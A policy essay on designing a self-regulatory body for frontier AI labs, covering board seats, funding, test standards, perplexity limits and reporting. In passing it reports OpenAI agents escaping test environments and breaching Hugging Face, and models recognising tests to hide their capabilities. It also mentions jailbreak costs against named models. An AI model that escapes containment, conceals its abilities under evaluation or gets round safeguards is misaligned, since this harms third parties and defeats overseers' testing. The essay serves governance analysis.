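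Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who opposed the government-backed version of the body, published a letter supporting open-weight models in July 2026. The biggest AI companies except Anthropic signed it (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so it benefits commercially from having many of them. The letter suggests that the large labs don't all want to shut out open-weight developers. If SAFA did shut them out, it might happen without anyone planning it, because the rules suited companies that keep their weights secret.

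The harshest criticism came from Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI for banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called the large labs' plans "a cartel by any other name" in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which Cohere published on 13 September 2026. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them while also deciding how fast the technology should advance.

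Gomez's main precedent is credit rating. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three firms special status as rating agencies and never published the criteria for earning it. By Gomez's account, 25 years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to securities built on risky mortgages. The case supports publishing clear admission criteria and letting any firm that meets them join. It is weaker evidence that closed membership caused the bad ratings, because the companies selling the securities also paid for the ratings. With more agencies to choose from, the sellers could have shopped around for the most generous one.

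Gomez also compares the labs' plans to the exemption from competition law that European car makers won in 1985. The car makers had argued that cars were so complex and dangerous that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them. Labs can make a similar argument about AI, and it may be true, but acting on it would still give them power over their competitors.

Cohere competes with the labs it criticises, so it has an interest in weakening their plan. But its complaint would still apply after a move to government supervision. Under Thomas's design, a Canadian lab above the threshold would have to follow the American body's rules in the American market but could not vote on them.

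Firms that feel excluded can also organise separately. By August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance had more than 120 members and had proposed its own guidelines, called SAFE (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). A second set of standards could keep SAFA's founders from imposing their preferences on everyone, but it could also let a lab choose the less strict set.

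### Fixed costs and small labs

Much of the cost of following safety rules is fixed. A lab needs people to run tests, write reports and answer an auditor's questions however many customers it has. Because large labs can spread that cost over far more revenue, applying the same rules to every lab may protect the large ones from smaller competitors.

Thomas replies that any costs of taking part "pale beside frontier-scale compute", and a rough calculation supports this. If a lab needs ten more engineers at $1 million a year each, Thomas's benchmark for hiring good ones, the extra $10 million is 0.1 percent of the budget of a lab that spends $10 billion a year and 2 percent for one that spends $500 million. The smaller lab's burden is twenty times as heavy relative to its budget, but 2 percent would seldom decide whether a company survives.

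The reply fails for developers that do not train at that scale. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training with 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, but training with 10²⁴ costs only about $1.4 million. The same ten engineers would cost seven times as much as the smaller training run. Thomas's computation threshold keeps such a lab out of the body, but the capability test meant to replace it could bring the lab in. As the test gets better at catching dangerous models that were cheap to train, it becomes harder to justify the burden on their developers by pointing to the cost of training.

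Delay also costs small firms more than wages do. A start-up that spends $500 million a year would spend about $41 million waiting out a thirty-day review before it could sell its new model. A large lab would have other products to sell in the meantime.

Even firms below the threshold may feel pressure to comply. Thomas suggests that the government could buy AI only from companies that follow the body's approved standards, and private customers might copy that rule. A small developer would then have to bear the costs of complying to compete for those contracts, despite having no vote on the standards. Cheaper tests for low-risk models, shared testing tools and a deadline for the body's decisions would help.

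### One seat per firm or elected seats

Giving each member a board seat is the obvious choice for a small group of founders, because each would know that the others could not ignore it. This works less well as the group grows. If independent members must outnumber labs by two, a board with three labs has eight seats and a board with fifteen labs has 32. Thomas also worries that a firm with its own seat can push for rules that hurt its competitors more than itself.

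Thomas proposes that member firms elect a smaller number of industry representatives, since candidates who need other firms' votes have to consider more than one company's interests. Each founder could keep a seat until membership passed a set number. Elections protect small labs only if the voting rules stop large labs from taking every elected seat. Under simple majority voting, three large labs in a five-member body could fill them all by voting together. Investments between companies make such blocs more likely. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

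FINRA reduces this problem by reserving seats for firms of different sizes. Small brokerages, with up to 150 registered staff, elect three governors, mid-size firms elect one, and large firms, with 500 or more, elect three. FINRA (2026) counted 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones in its election notice. Each large firm has about 18 times as much representation as each small firm, but the large firms can't take the small firms' seats.

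FINRA's nominating committee proposes candidates, and others can stand if at least 3 percent of the firms in their size group sign a petition. In 2026, a candidate for the small-firm seat needed 86 signatures. The committee nominated nobody for that seat, so only candidates who petitioned could stand. FINRA announced in July that Jay Gettenberg, the head of a small brokerage, had won.

AI has far fewer companies than stockbroking, so a few seats for small labs might represent only two or three firms. The seats would still give those firms access to drafts, a chance to object early and a vote.

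### What an independent majority can stop

Thomas wants independent members to outnumber industry members by two or three, and reports that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A proposal needs 12 of the 22 votes to pass. If all ten industry governors vote together, they need two public governors to join them to pass a proposal. They need only one to block a proposal, so the public governors can pass something against a united industry only if all twelve agree.

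FINRA's board page currently lists 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. The industry governors would need two more votes for a majority, one of which could be the chief executive's. FINRA's rules allow up to 25 board members, and any extra seats go to public governors.

| Board | Votes needed to pass a proposal | Extra votes a united industry bloc needs |
|---|---|---|
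| 12 public, 10 industry | 12 of 22 | 2 of 12 |
| 11 public, 10 industry, chief executive | 12 of 22 | 2 of 12, including the chief executive |
| 14 public, 10 industry, chief executive | 13 of 25 | 3 of 15 |
| 5 public, 3 industry | 5 of 8 | 2 of 5 |

When public members outnumber industry members by the same margin, a small board can offer better protection against industry control than a large one. To win a vote, an industry bloc has to persuade two-fifths of the public members on a board of eight, but only a sixth on a board of 22.

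These figures describe the worst case, since labs often disagree. Meta and Anthropic would probably vote differently on a rule about testing before release. Labs are more likely to unite on questions that affect them all similarly, such as how much they must publish or how large the penalties are.

The majority's value also depends on how independent the public members are. FINRA's public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a broker or an SRO, but they may have had one in the past. The eleven on the current board include a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley and two former directors of the SEC division that oversees trading. They know the industry well, which helps them question its executives but may also lead them to share its assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues describe a concern about "composition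 drift", in which changes in public members' conflicts of interest gradually move a board away from public priorities.

Thomas has a rule meant to keep industry from choosing sympathetic outsiders as independent governors. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each candidate, who would then need separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. The supervisor could veto the choice. Suppose a board has ten industry governors and twelve independent seats, one of them empty. Under an ordinary vote, the ten industry governors and one independent could fill the seat, since 11 is a majority of 21. Under Thomas's rule, the candidate would need at least six votes from each group.

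The rule also gives industry a veto, because five of its ten governors can block any candidate. Eventually, every independent seat would be held by someone industry had accepted, and an outspoken critic of the labs might never get one. Industry could also gain by delaying appointments. If only sitting members count towards a majority, one vacancy cuts the number of independent votes an industry bloc needs from two to one. With three vacancies, the ten industry governors outnumber the nine independents and can pass measures without independent support. A deadline would remove the incentive to delay, for instance by letting the independent members fill a seat alone after ninety days.

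This leaves open who picks the first independent members. In Thomas's plan, the law would either name them or set up a selection committee that included industry, the supervisor, political representatives and civil society. SAFA's founders would have to choose them without a law. People discussed as its scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both have relevant expertise, but Christiano's position at the foundation would probably conflict with a FINRA-style independence rule if SAFA applied one to its advisers.

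### Seats for the public

Independent members don't necessarily represent the public. FINRA's board appoints its own public governors, who count as "public" mainly because they have no current ties to the industry. Critics of the AI labs want governance that does represent the public. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) objects that a handful of executives and officials make decisions in private about risks that everyone else has to bear. It calls for representative, transparent and accountable governance, and cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The poll suggests wide support for outside standards, but it doesn't show whom a governing body should appoint.

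Nguyen and colleagues expect the public to distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Nguyen also told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that AI evaluation needed more voices from outside the labs and governments.

A body could let consumer groups, trade unions or scientific academies choose some of its members directly. Industry could not veto these members, but the founders would still decide which organisations could choose them, and those organisations might want to discuss harms that the body was not meant to cover. These members would also have limited voting power. If outside groups filled three of twelve public seats, an industry bloc could still seek its two extra votes among the other nine.

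These members might have more influence through publicity than through votes. If any board member could publish a dissent, a single critic could tell outsiders that the majority had weakened a rule and why. Published dissents would suit a body that relies on open reporting, as long as they did not reveal proprietary information.

### Fees, levies and endowments

Hassabis recommended that industry fund the standards body's staff and computing power. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the Trump administration would fund its own version. Industry money makes a body easier to start, but a large contributor can influence it without asking for a favour if the body's staff know their jobs depend on that company staying.

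Suppose the body costs $100 million a year and three founders share the bill equally. If one leaves, the body has to cut a third of its budget or the other two have to pay 50 percent more each. Adding members reduces this dependence, but with ten members an equal fee would still be $10 million, which is a lot for a small lab. Fees based on revenue are fairer to small labs but increase the influence of the largest. A lab with 60 percent of the members' combined revenue would pay $60 million and could threaten to withdraw most of the budget. The founders could limit any one member's share to, say, 20 percent, but they would then need at least five substantial contributors.

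Thomas prefers a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. If those companies sold $200 billion of computing a year, a levy of 0.05 percent would raise $100 million. No single AI developer could cut off the body's funding, and the levy would also cover foreign and open-weight models running on American computers. The law would set minimum and maximum rates to keep the body from being underfunded or growing without limit.

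Google, Microsoft and Amazon would still matter under this system, because they both develop AI and sell computing power. Labs with their own data centres would escape the levy unless it counted the computing they supply to themselves. The greatest difficulty is that a voluntary body cannot impose a levy. Cloud companies could agree to pay one, but they could also stop paying, so it would in effect be a membership fee.

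An endowment gives contributors the least influence once they have paid. *AI Governance* (2026), a paper published by the Technology Policy Institute, proposes an endowed research institute to study AI companies and regulation. Donors could not take their money back, so they could not punish the institute for findings they disliked. *AI Governance* argues that industry-funded bodies tend towards consensus and that government ones are politically fragile, citing the US AI Safety Institute, which the government repurposed after less than two years.

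A permanent endowment would be expensive for a standards body. With 4 percent of the capital spent each year, a budget of $100 million would require an endowment of $2.5 billion. A fixed five-year fund would need only about $500 million, but the staff would start worrying about renewal well before the money ran out. Donors would have the most influence at the start, when they chose the trustees and wrote the body's purpose into its founding documents. Money that nobody can withdraw protects a body that annoys its donors for good reasons, but it also protects one that does poor work.

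Nguyen and colleagues would let industry pay for shared testing tools, but not for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Industry influence could do the most damage in the specifications, since a small change in a definition can turn a failed test into a pass. Thomas considers funding from Congress too unstable, and a voluntary body would probably depend on foundations or individual donors to fund the specifications. It would need to disclose any ties those funders have to AI companies.

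## Turning published principles into standards that can be checked

A principle states an aim, while a standard is specific enough for an outsider to judge whether a lab met it. Most of what the labs had jointly published by December 2026 was closer to principle. Any body they form would have to do the harder work of writing standards, because it can't fairly suspend a member or publicly name it for lacking prudence without first defining what prudence requires.

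### The Dumfries House Principles

The ten Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 show how much a general text can cover. They describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and say that prudence at the frontier is common sense. They also say that AI must serve people and the environment, that power over it should not be unaccountable, and that humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest. The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one. Under them, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and it should expand fulfilling work and access to education.

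Hardly any lab would admit to breaking one of these principles. The practical implications listed under each are more concrete. According to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), one is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. An outsider could check whether a hospital offers such an appeal. But the hospital usually didn't build the model, so a standard would also have to specify whether the hospital or the developer must provide the appeal, for which decisions and how quickly.

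It is also unclear who has to follow the principles. LaCasse reported that companies signed on to them, but according to Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026), the text lists no signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names companies whose staff took part and says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. In the same announcement, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said engineers now had to put them into practice, with clear accountability at each stage of a system's life.

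Vague principles can still be useful. Thesis9 predicts that campaigners and journalists will quote them against a company that later does the opposite. This works best in flagrant cases, such as a product designed to manipulate children, and poorly when a lab and its critics disagree about whether it was prudent.

### Five steps from a principle to a standard

To turn a principle into a standard, the body must name the risk, choose a measure, set a threshold, decide what happens when a model reaches it, and specify the evidence required. For example, it could make "prudence at the frontier" more concrete by requiring labs to test models for dangerous capabilities before release.

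"Dangerous capabilities" could mean many things, so the body has to name the specific risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focuses on severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That definition sets how bad an outcome must be but doesn't specify what a model would have to do to cause it. A narrower risk, such as a model helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, is easier to test.

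A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum already describes a way to measure how much a model would help a novice carry out a biological attack. Novices simulate the main steps, some with access to the model and some without, and the measure is the difference between the two groups' success rates. The lab should run the exercise on a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, since refusals would hide what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

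The threshold has to allow for chance. If 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 22 of another 100 succeed with it, the increase is 12 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22 points. If the limit is 20 points, a lab could say it passed because 12 is below 20, and a critic could say it failed because the true figure might be 22. The standard should specify in advance which number counts. If the top of the interval has to be below 20, the lab fails. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to about 7 to 17 points and the lab passes. Under this rule, uncertainty counts against the lab, which gives it a reason to run a more precise test.

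Next, the standard must specify what a lab has to do if its model exceeds the limit. It could forbid release until the model's safeguards withstand a determined attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use, which makes it hard for the others to call it impractical.

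Finally, the lab needs to produce evidence. Filing a dated test plan before the results are known prevents the lab from running five versions of the exercise and submitting the most flattering one. A summary of the results and an attestation (a statement signed by a named officer) would make it harder to blame a junior employee for a false report. None of these documents needs to contain the biological details or the model's weights.

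| Step | A version too vague to check | A version an outsider could judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Dangerous capabilities | Helping people with basic training make a biological weapon |
| Measure | Appropriate testing | Novices' success rates in a simulated task, with and without the model |
| Threshold | Significant added risk | The top of the 95 percent interval for the increase must be below 20 points |
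| Action | Suitable mitigations | No release until safeguards withstand attacks costing up to $50,000 |
| Evidence | The lab confirms that it tested | A test plan filed in advance, a summary of results and a signed attestation |

The numbers in the right-hand column are illustrative, and the body's members would probably argue about them most. The members would also have to define "release". In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. A Google executive said the company considered the release experimental, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). If the standard left the word undefined, a lab could delay its tests by calling a popular product a preview. Several of the incidents of 2026 also began inside test environments, before any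 release, so the body might do better to require the exercise before a lab's own staff start using a model widely.

### A rating without a threshold

The FMF's jailbreak framework covers the first two steps of this procedure. It identifies a risk, cyberattacks by people who get around a model's safeguards, and provides four scores as a measure. It sets no threshold and specifies no action.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. CVSS began as a way to compare flaws, and other organisations later built requirements on it. Under the payment card industry's security standard, for example, a company generally fails its external scan if the scan finds a flaw rated 4.0 or higher. The FMF's members could build a similar requirement on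 the jailbreak framework, such as a promise to block any jailbreak in the top tier within seven days.

The labs would first need to know that two people rating the same jailbreak would put it in the same tier. Experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is used to rate the severity of software flaws, is discouraging. Wunder and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked CVSS users to rate a set of flaws, and later had 59 of them rate the same flaws again. Of those 59, 68% gave different severity ratings the second time. If a top rating triggered an expensive repair, a lab rating jailbreaks of its own models would also have a reason to choose the lower tier whenever it was unsure.

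The Frontier Model Forum plans to test whether assessors agree and whether higher ratings correspond to greater risk. It will consult its members when it reviews the public comments, so the companies whose products the framework rates will have a large say in the next version. Testing a rating before attaching a penalty to it is sensible, and the delay becomes a problem only if the testing never leads to a requirement.

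### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a much more ambitious standard, a limit on the capability of models. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman suggested that labs agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Their preferred measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier.

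Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, its loss is

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower numbers mean better prediction.

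OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to commit not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

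Perplexity might give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki argues that better prediction is the main source of surprising new capabilities, and he expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test could hide what it can do, but it would have more difficulty manipulating its loss during pretraining, before a lab has trained it to act as an assistant. Labs already track perplexity, so producing the figure would take little extra work.

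Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and explaining why he would not rely on it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on loss would therefore treat them as equally capable. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, and warns that labs under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

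OpenAI's history supports Kaplan's first objection. Mowshowitz (2026) noticed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Labs that had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than GPT-4's loss could therefore have made most of the progress of those years. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how fast models improve when perplexity stays the same. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same is true of leading labs, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers neatly, and labs that could improve their models only through later training would probably get better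 at it.

Comparing labs is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026) writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −90 for both. If one model splits the file into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses are 0.90 and 0.72. If the rules didn't allow a loss below 0.75, only the second model would be in breach. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, but only if both labs used the same text. They can't use a well-known text, because their models have probably seen it in training, and each lab now uses its own private code. The body could commission new text for every round of measurement.

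The objections don't defeat Pachocki's proposal, because it allows for other measurements alongside perplexity. But they suggest that loss would work better as a trigger for more testing than as a limit. A lab whose loss fell below 0.70 would have to run a demanding set of capability tests, and a lab above that figure would still have to run the ordinary ones. The proposal also needs the rest of the five steps. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that crossed it.

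### When to prefer a principle to a rule

Precise rules take time to write, and AI models may change faster than a committee can write them. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one. A committee could easily spend that long on definitions. The labs agreed on the Dumfries principles in under three months, largely because they left out the definitions.

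Someone eventually has to supply the detail that a principle leaves out. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that a precise rule takes more work to write than a vague norm but less to apply, so it is worth writing when the same situation comes up often. (Lawyers often use "standard" for the vague norm, the opposite of its meaning here.) Companies report thousands of software flaws, and a fixed scale for rating them avoids an argument about each one. Labs release only a few leading models a year, and each can do things its predecessors could not, so a principle suits them better, with someone to judge each case.

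A body with limited powers would struggle to judge individual cases. It would need to see the facts, many of which are proprietary, and to persuade a member's competitors and the public that its verdict was fair. Precise rules require less trust in the body, because anyone with the evidence can apply them.

Precise standards also encourage evasion. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met a precise emissions standard only because their software recognised the official test and reduced pollution while it was running. A lab could similarly comply with the novice exercise above but defeat its purpose by recruiting unusually inept novices, giving them too little time or splitting one dangerous ability between two models.

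A vague principle is even easier to evade than an exact rule, because the lab can interpret it in its own favor. It may be best for the body to write exact rules for the situations it understands and add a general duty not to arrange tests or releases to defeat the rules' purpose. It could also make each rule expire after a set period, such as twelve months, to force members to update it. A lab that departed from a rule because its model was unusual would have to publish its reasons beforehand.

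### How well labs kept earlier pledges

The labs' record gives some idea of what happens when a promise leaves out the threshold or the evidence. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including expert testing before release, security for model weights and public reports on what models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them.

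The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best, with 83 percent. The worst area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues scored what companies had disclosed, so the 11 companies that scored zero may have protected their weights without saying so publicly. Secrecy is also more defensible about security than about other subjects, because a detailed description of a lab's defences could help a thief. But the commitment didn't specify any evidence that a lab could safely publish, such as a certificate from a security auditor, so two years later the public couldn't tell whether most of the companies had kept it.

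Pledges with a date are easier to assess. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually made this promise, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) lists 12 that had published frameworks. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in time for the summit and said that a final version would follow within three months, but did not publish one until August. Because xAI had announced a date, anyone could see that it was late. However, a lab can meet such a deadline with a weak framework, so counting published frameworks doesn't measure their quality.

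A number doesn't help much if only the company can check it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. The team never received anything close to that, according to unnamed sources in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024). The promise did not specify how much computing power OpenAI had or how much the team should get each year, and outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people talked to a reporter.

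Companies can also write exceptions into a promise. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework said "we may adjust our requirements" if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). A reasonable argument for such a clause is that restraint by one lab may achieve little while others race. The clause would be easier to accept if OpenAI had to show publicly which rival had triggered it and which requirement had changed. In a body with common standards, the members could decide together whether the condition had been met, instead of leaving that decision to the lab that wants the exception.

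### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has the longest record of trying to turn shared principles into better conduct. In December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a pesticide plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary in Bhopal and killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical producers' association launched Responsible Care the next year. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the large American companies, adopted it in 1988 and required its members to participate.

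The American programme began with ten guiding principles, much like the Dumfries text, but the association then wrote six codes of practice. These covered community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks), distribution, employee health and safety, and product stewardship (care for how customers use and dispose of chemicals). Together they contained more than a hundred management practices.

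The codes named the risks and the actions in some detail but were weaker on thresholds and evidence. For instance, they required members to have a programme for reducing pollution but didn't say by how much. Companies rated their own progress on each practice and sent the ratings to the association, and for more than a decade no outside auditor had to confirm them.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. They followed about 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American plants have to report their releases of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more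 than comparable non-members to begin with, and they improved more slowly after joining.

The comparison does not prove that membership slowed anyone down, because companies chose whether to join and members may have faced harder problems than non-members. Still, it offers little evidence that the programme worked. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can enjoy the better reputation the programme brings without doing the work.

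The dirtier companies' eagerness to join is an example of adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people the offerer least wants. A badge of responsibility is most valuable to a company with a bad record, so such companies will join if the badge is easy to earn. In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared Responsible Care with programmes run by the forestry, textile and chemical distribution industries. Companies that polluted more tended to join programmes that had no explicit penalties. The forestry programme, which could expel members, did not show this pattern. Four programmes are a small sample, and the industries differ in many other ways, but the result fits the theory. An AI body with loose standards might likewise appeal most to the least responsible labs.

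In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies, using statistical methods meant to correct for companies' choice to join the programme. Participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

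Their 2013 study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found the opposite. Among 2,963 plants over the same years, participation reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent, which implies a fall from roughly 4.3 to 1.3.

| Study | What it compared | Result for Responsible Care members |
|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox, 2000 | Toxic releases at about 3,600 plants, 1987–1996 | Slower improvement than non-members |
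| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013 | Toxic releases at 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | 15.9 percent more pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013 | Accidents at 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | 69 percent fewer accidents |

The same two researchers studied the same programme in the same period, so differences in data or approach are less likely to explain the contradiction. Both results depend on how well their methods corrected for the fact that companies chose whether to join. If both are right, companies' private interests could explain the difference. An explosion destroys equipment, injures staff and makes the news, and after Bhopal it hurt the whole industry's standing. Routine emissions within a plant's legal limits did little of this, and cutting them cost money. The codes may have helped managers prevent accidents, which they already had reason to do.

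A body of AI labs could produce the same split. Its standards might well reduce embarrassing failures, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems, because every lab wants to avoid them and could learn how from the others. The standards would probably do less about risks that build up quietly inside a lab and cause it no trouble for years. The body would have to insist on numerical thresholds and evidence from outside the company for those risks.

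The chemical industry moved some way in that direction in the early 2000s. Its association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, replaced self-ratings with a requirement that independent auditors certify each member's management system, and began publishing performance figures for individual companies. The plant-level studies end in 2001, so they can't show whether certification helped. The auditors mainly check that a company has procedures for setting goals, measuring results and correcting problems. A plant can have all of these and still pollute more than its neighbour, but publishing each company's figures at least lets outsiders notice.

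## What members report, to whom, and what becomes public

Members could report to the public, to the body's staff or to one another. Outsiders need public reports to judge a lab. Through confidential reports, the staff can learn about failures that a lab would rather not make public, and a quick warning to other labs can help them avoid the same danger.

A single event may call for all of these, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity by its agents in May 2026, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's technical account, reported that the company then missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents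 were responsible.

If such a body had existed, OpenAI could have reported the earlier escapes to it in confidence, told other labs how the agents were getting out, and published a full account once it had fixed the problem. This would have worked only if OpenAI's staff had recognised that the early signs were worth reporting, so a body would need to give staff a list of events to report.

### What a lab could disclose without revealing secrets

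Much of what outsiders need to know about safety isn't proprietary. For example, a lab could disclose that it found a serious flaw on 3 March, promised to fix it by 2 April and still hadn't fixed it on 1 June. Readers would learn that the fix was two months late, but not how to exploit the flaw.

| Audience | What a lab could report | What it would probably withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Summaries of test methods and results, incidents that affected outsiders, exceptions the body granted, overdue fixes | Attack instructions, training methods, results for unreleased models |
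| The body's staff | Near misses, causes of incidents, progress on fixes | Model weights, source code, anything a court might order the body to hand over |
| Other members | Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, signs of an attacker | Weaknesses found only in its own product, capabilities that would reveal its lead |

If a lab publishes test results the day it gets them, even in summary, rivals can guess when its next model will come out. Publishing quarterly would reduce this problem, but the public would see the results somewhat later.

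### Warnings between labs

The labs already have a channel for warning one another. In March 2025 every member of the FMF signed an agreement on sharing safety information. The FMF's announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities and flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in a model's training data.
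- Threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models, including who they are and how they attack.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The sharing began among the FMF's six members. xAI was not one of them, so it might not hear about a jailbreak that also works on its own models. The FMF wants to extend the scheme to other frontier labs.

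In a February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the FMF said that its members had shared information under the agreement, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said it had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

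Outsiders can't verify much of this. The FMF didn't say how many warnings members had sent, which companies had sent them or how quickly, and it gave no example of a flaw that a member had fixed as a result. One company could have sent nearly all the warnings while the other five only read them. The FMF could publish how many warnings each member sent without revealing any jailbreaks, although a member that sent few might object.

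### Voluntary sharing and incident reports

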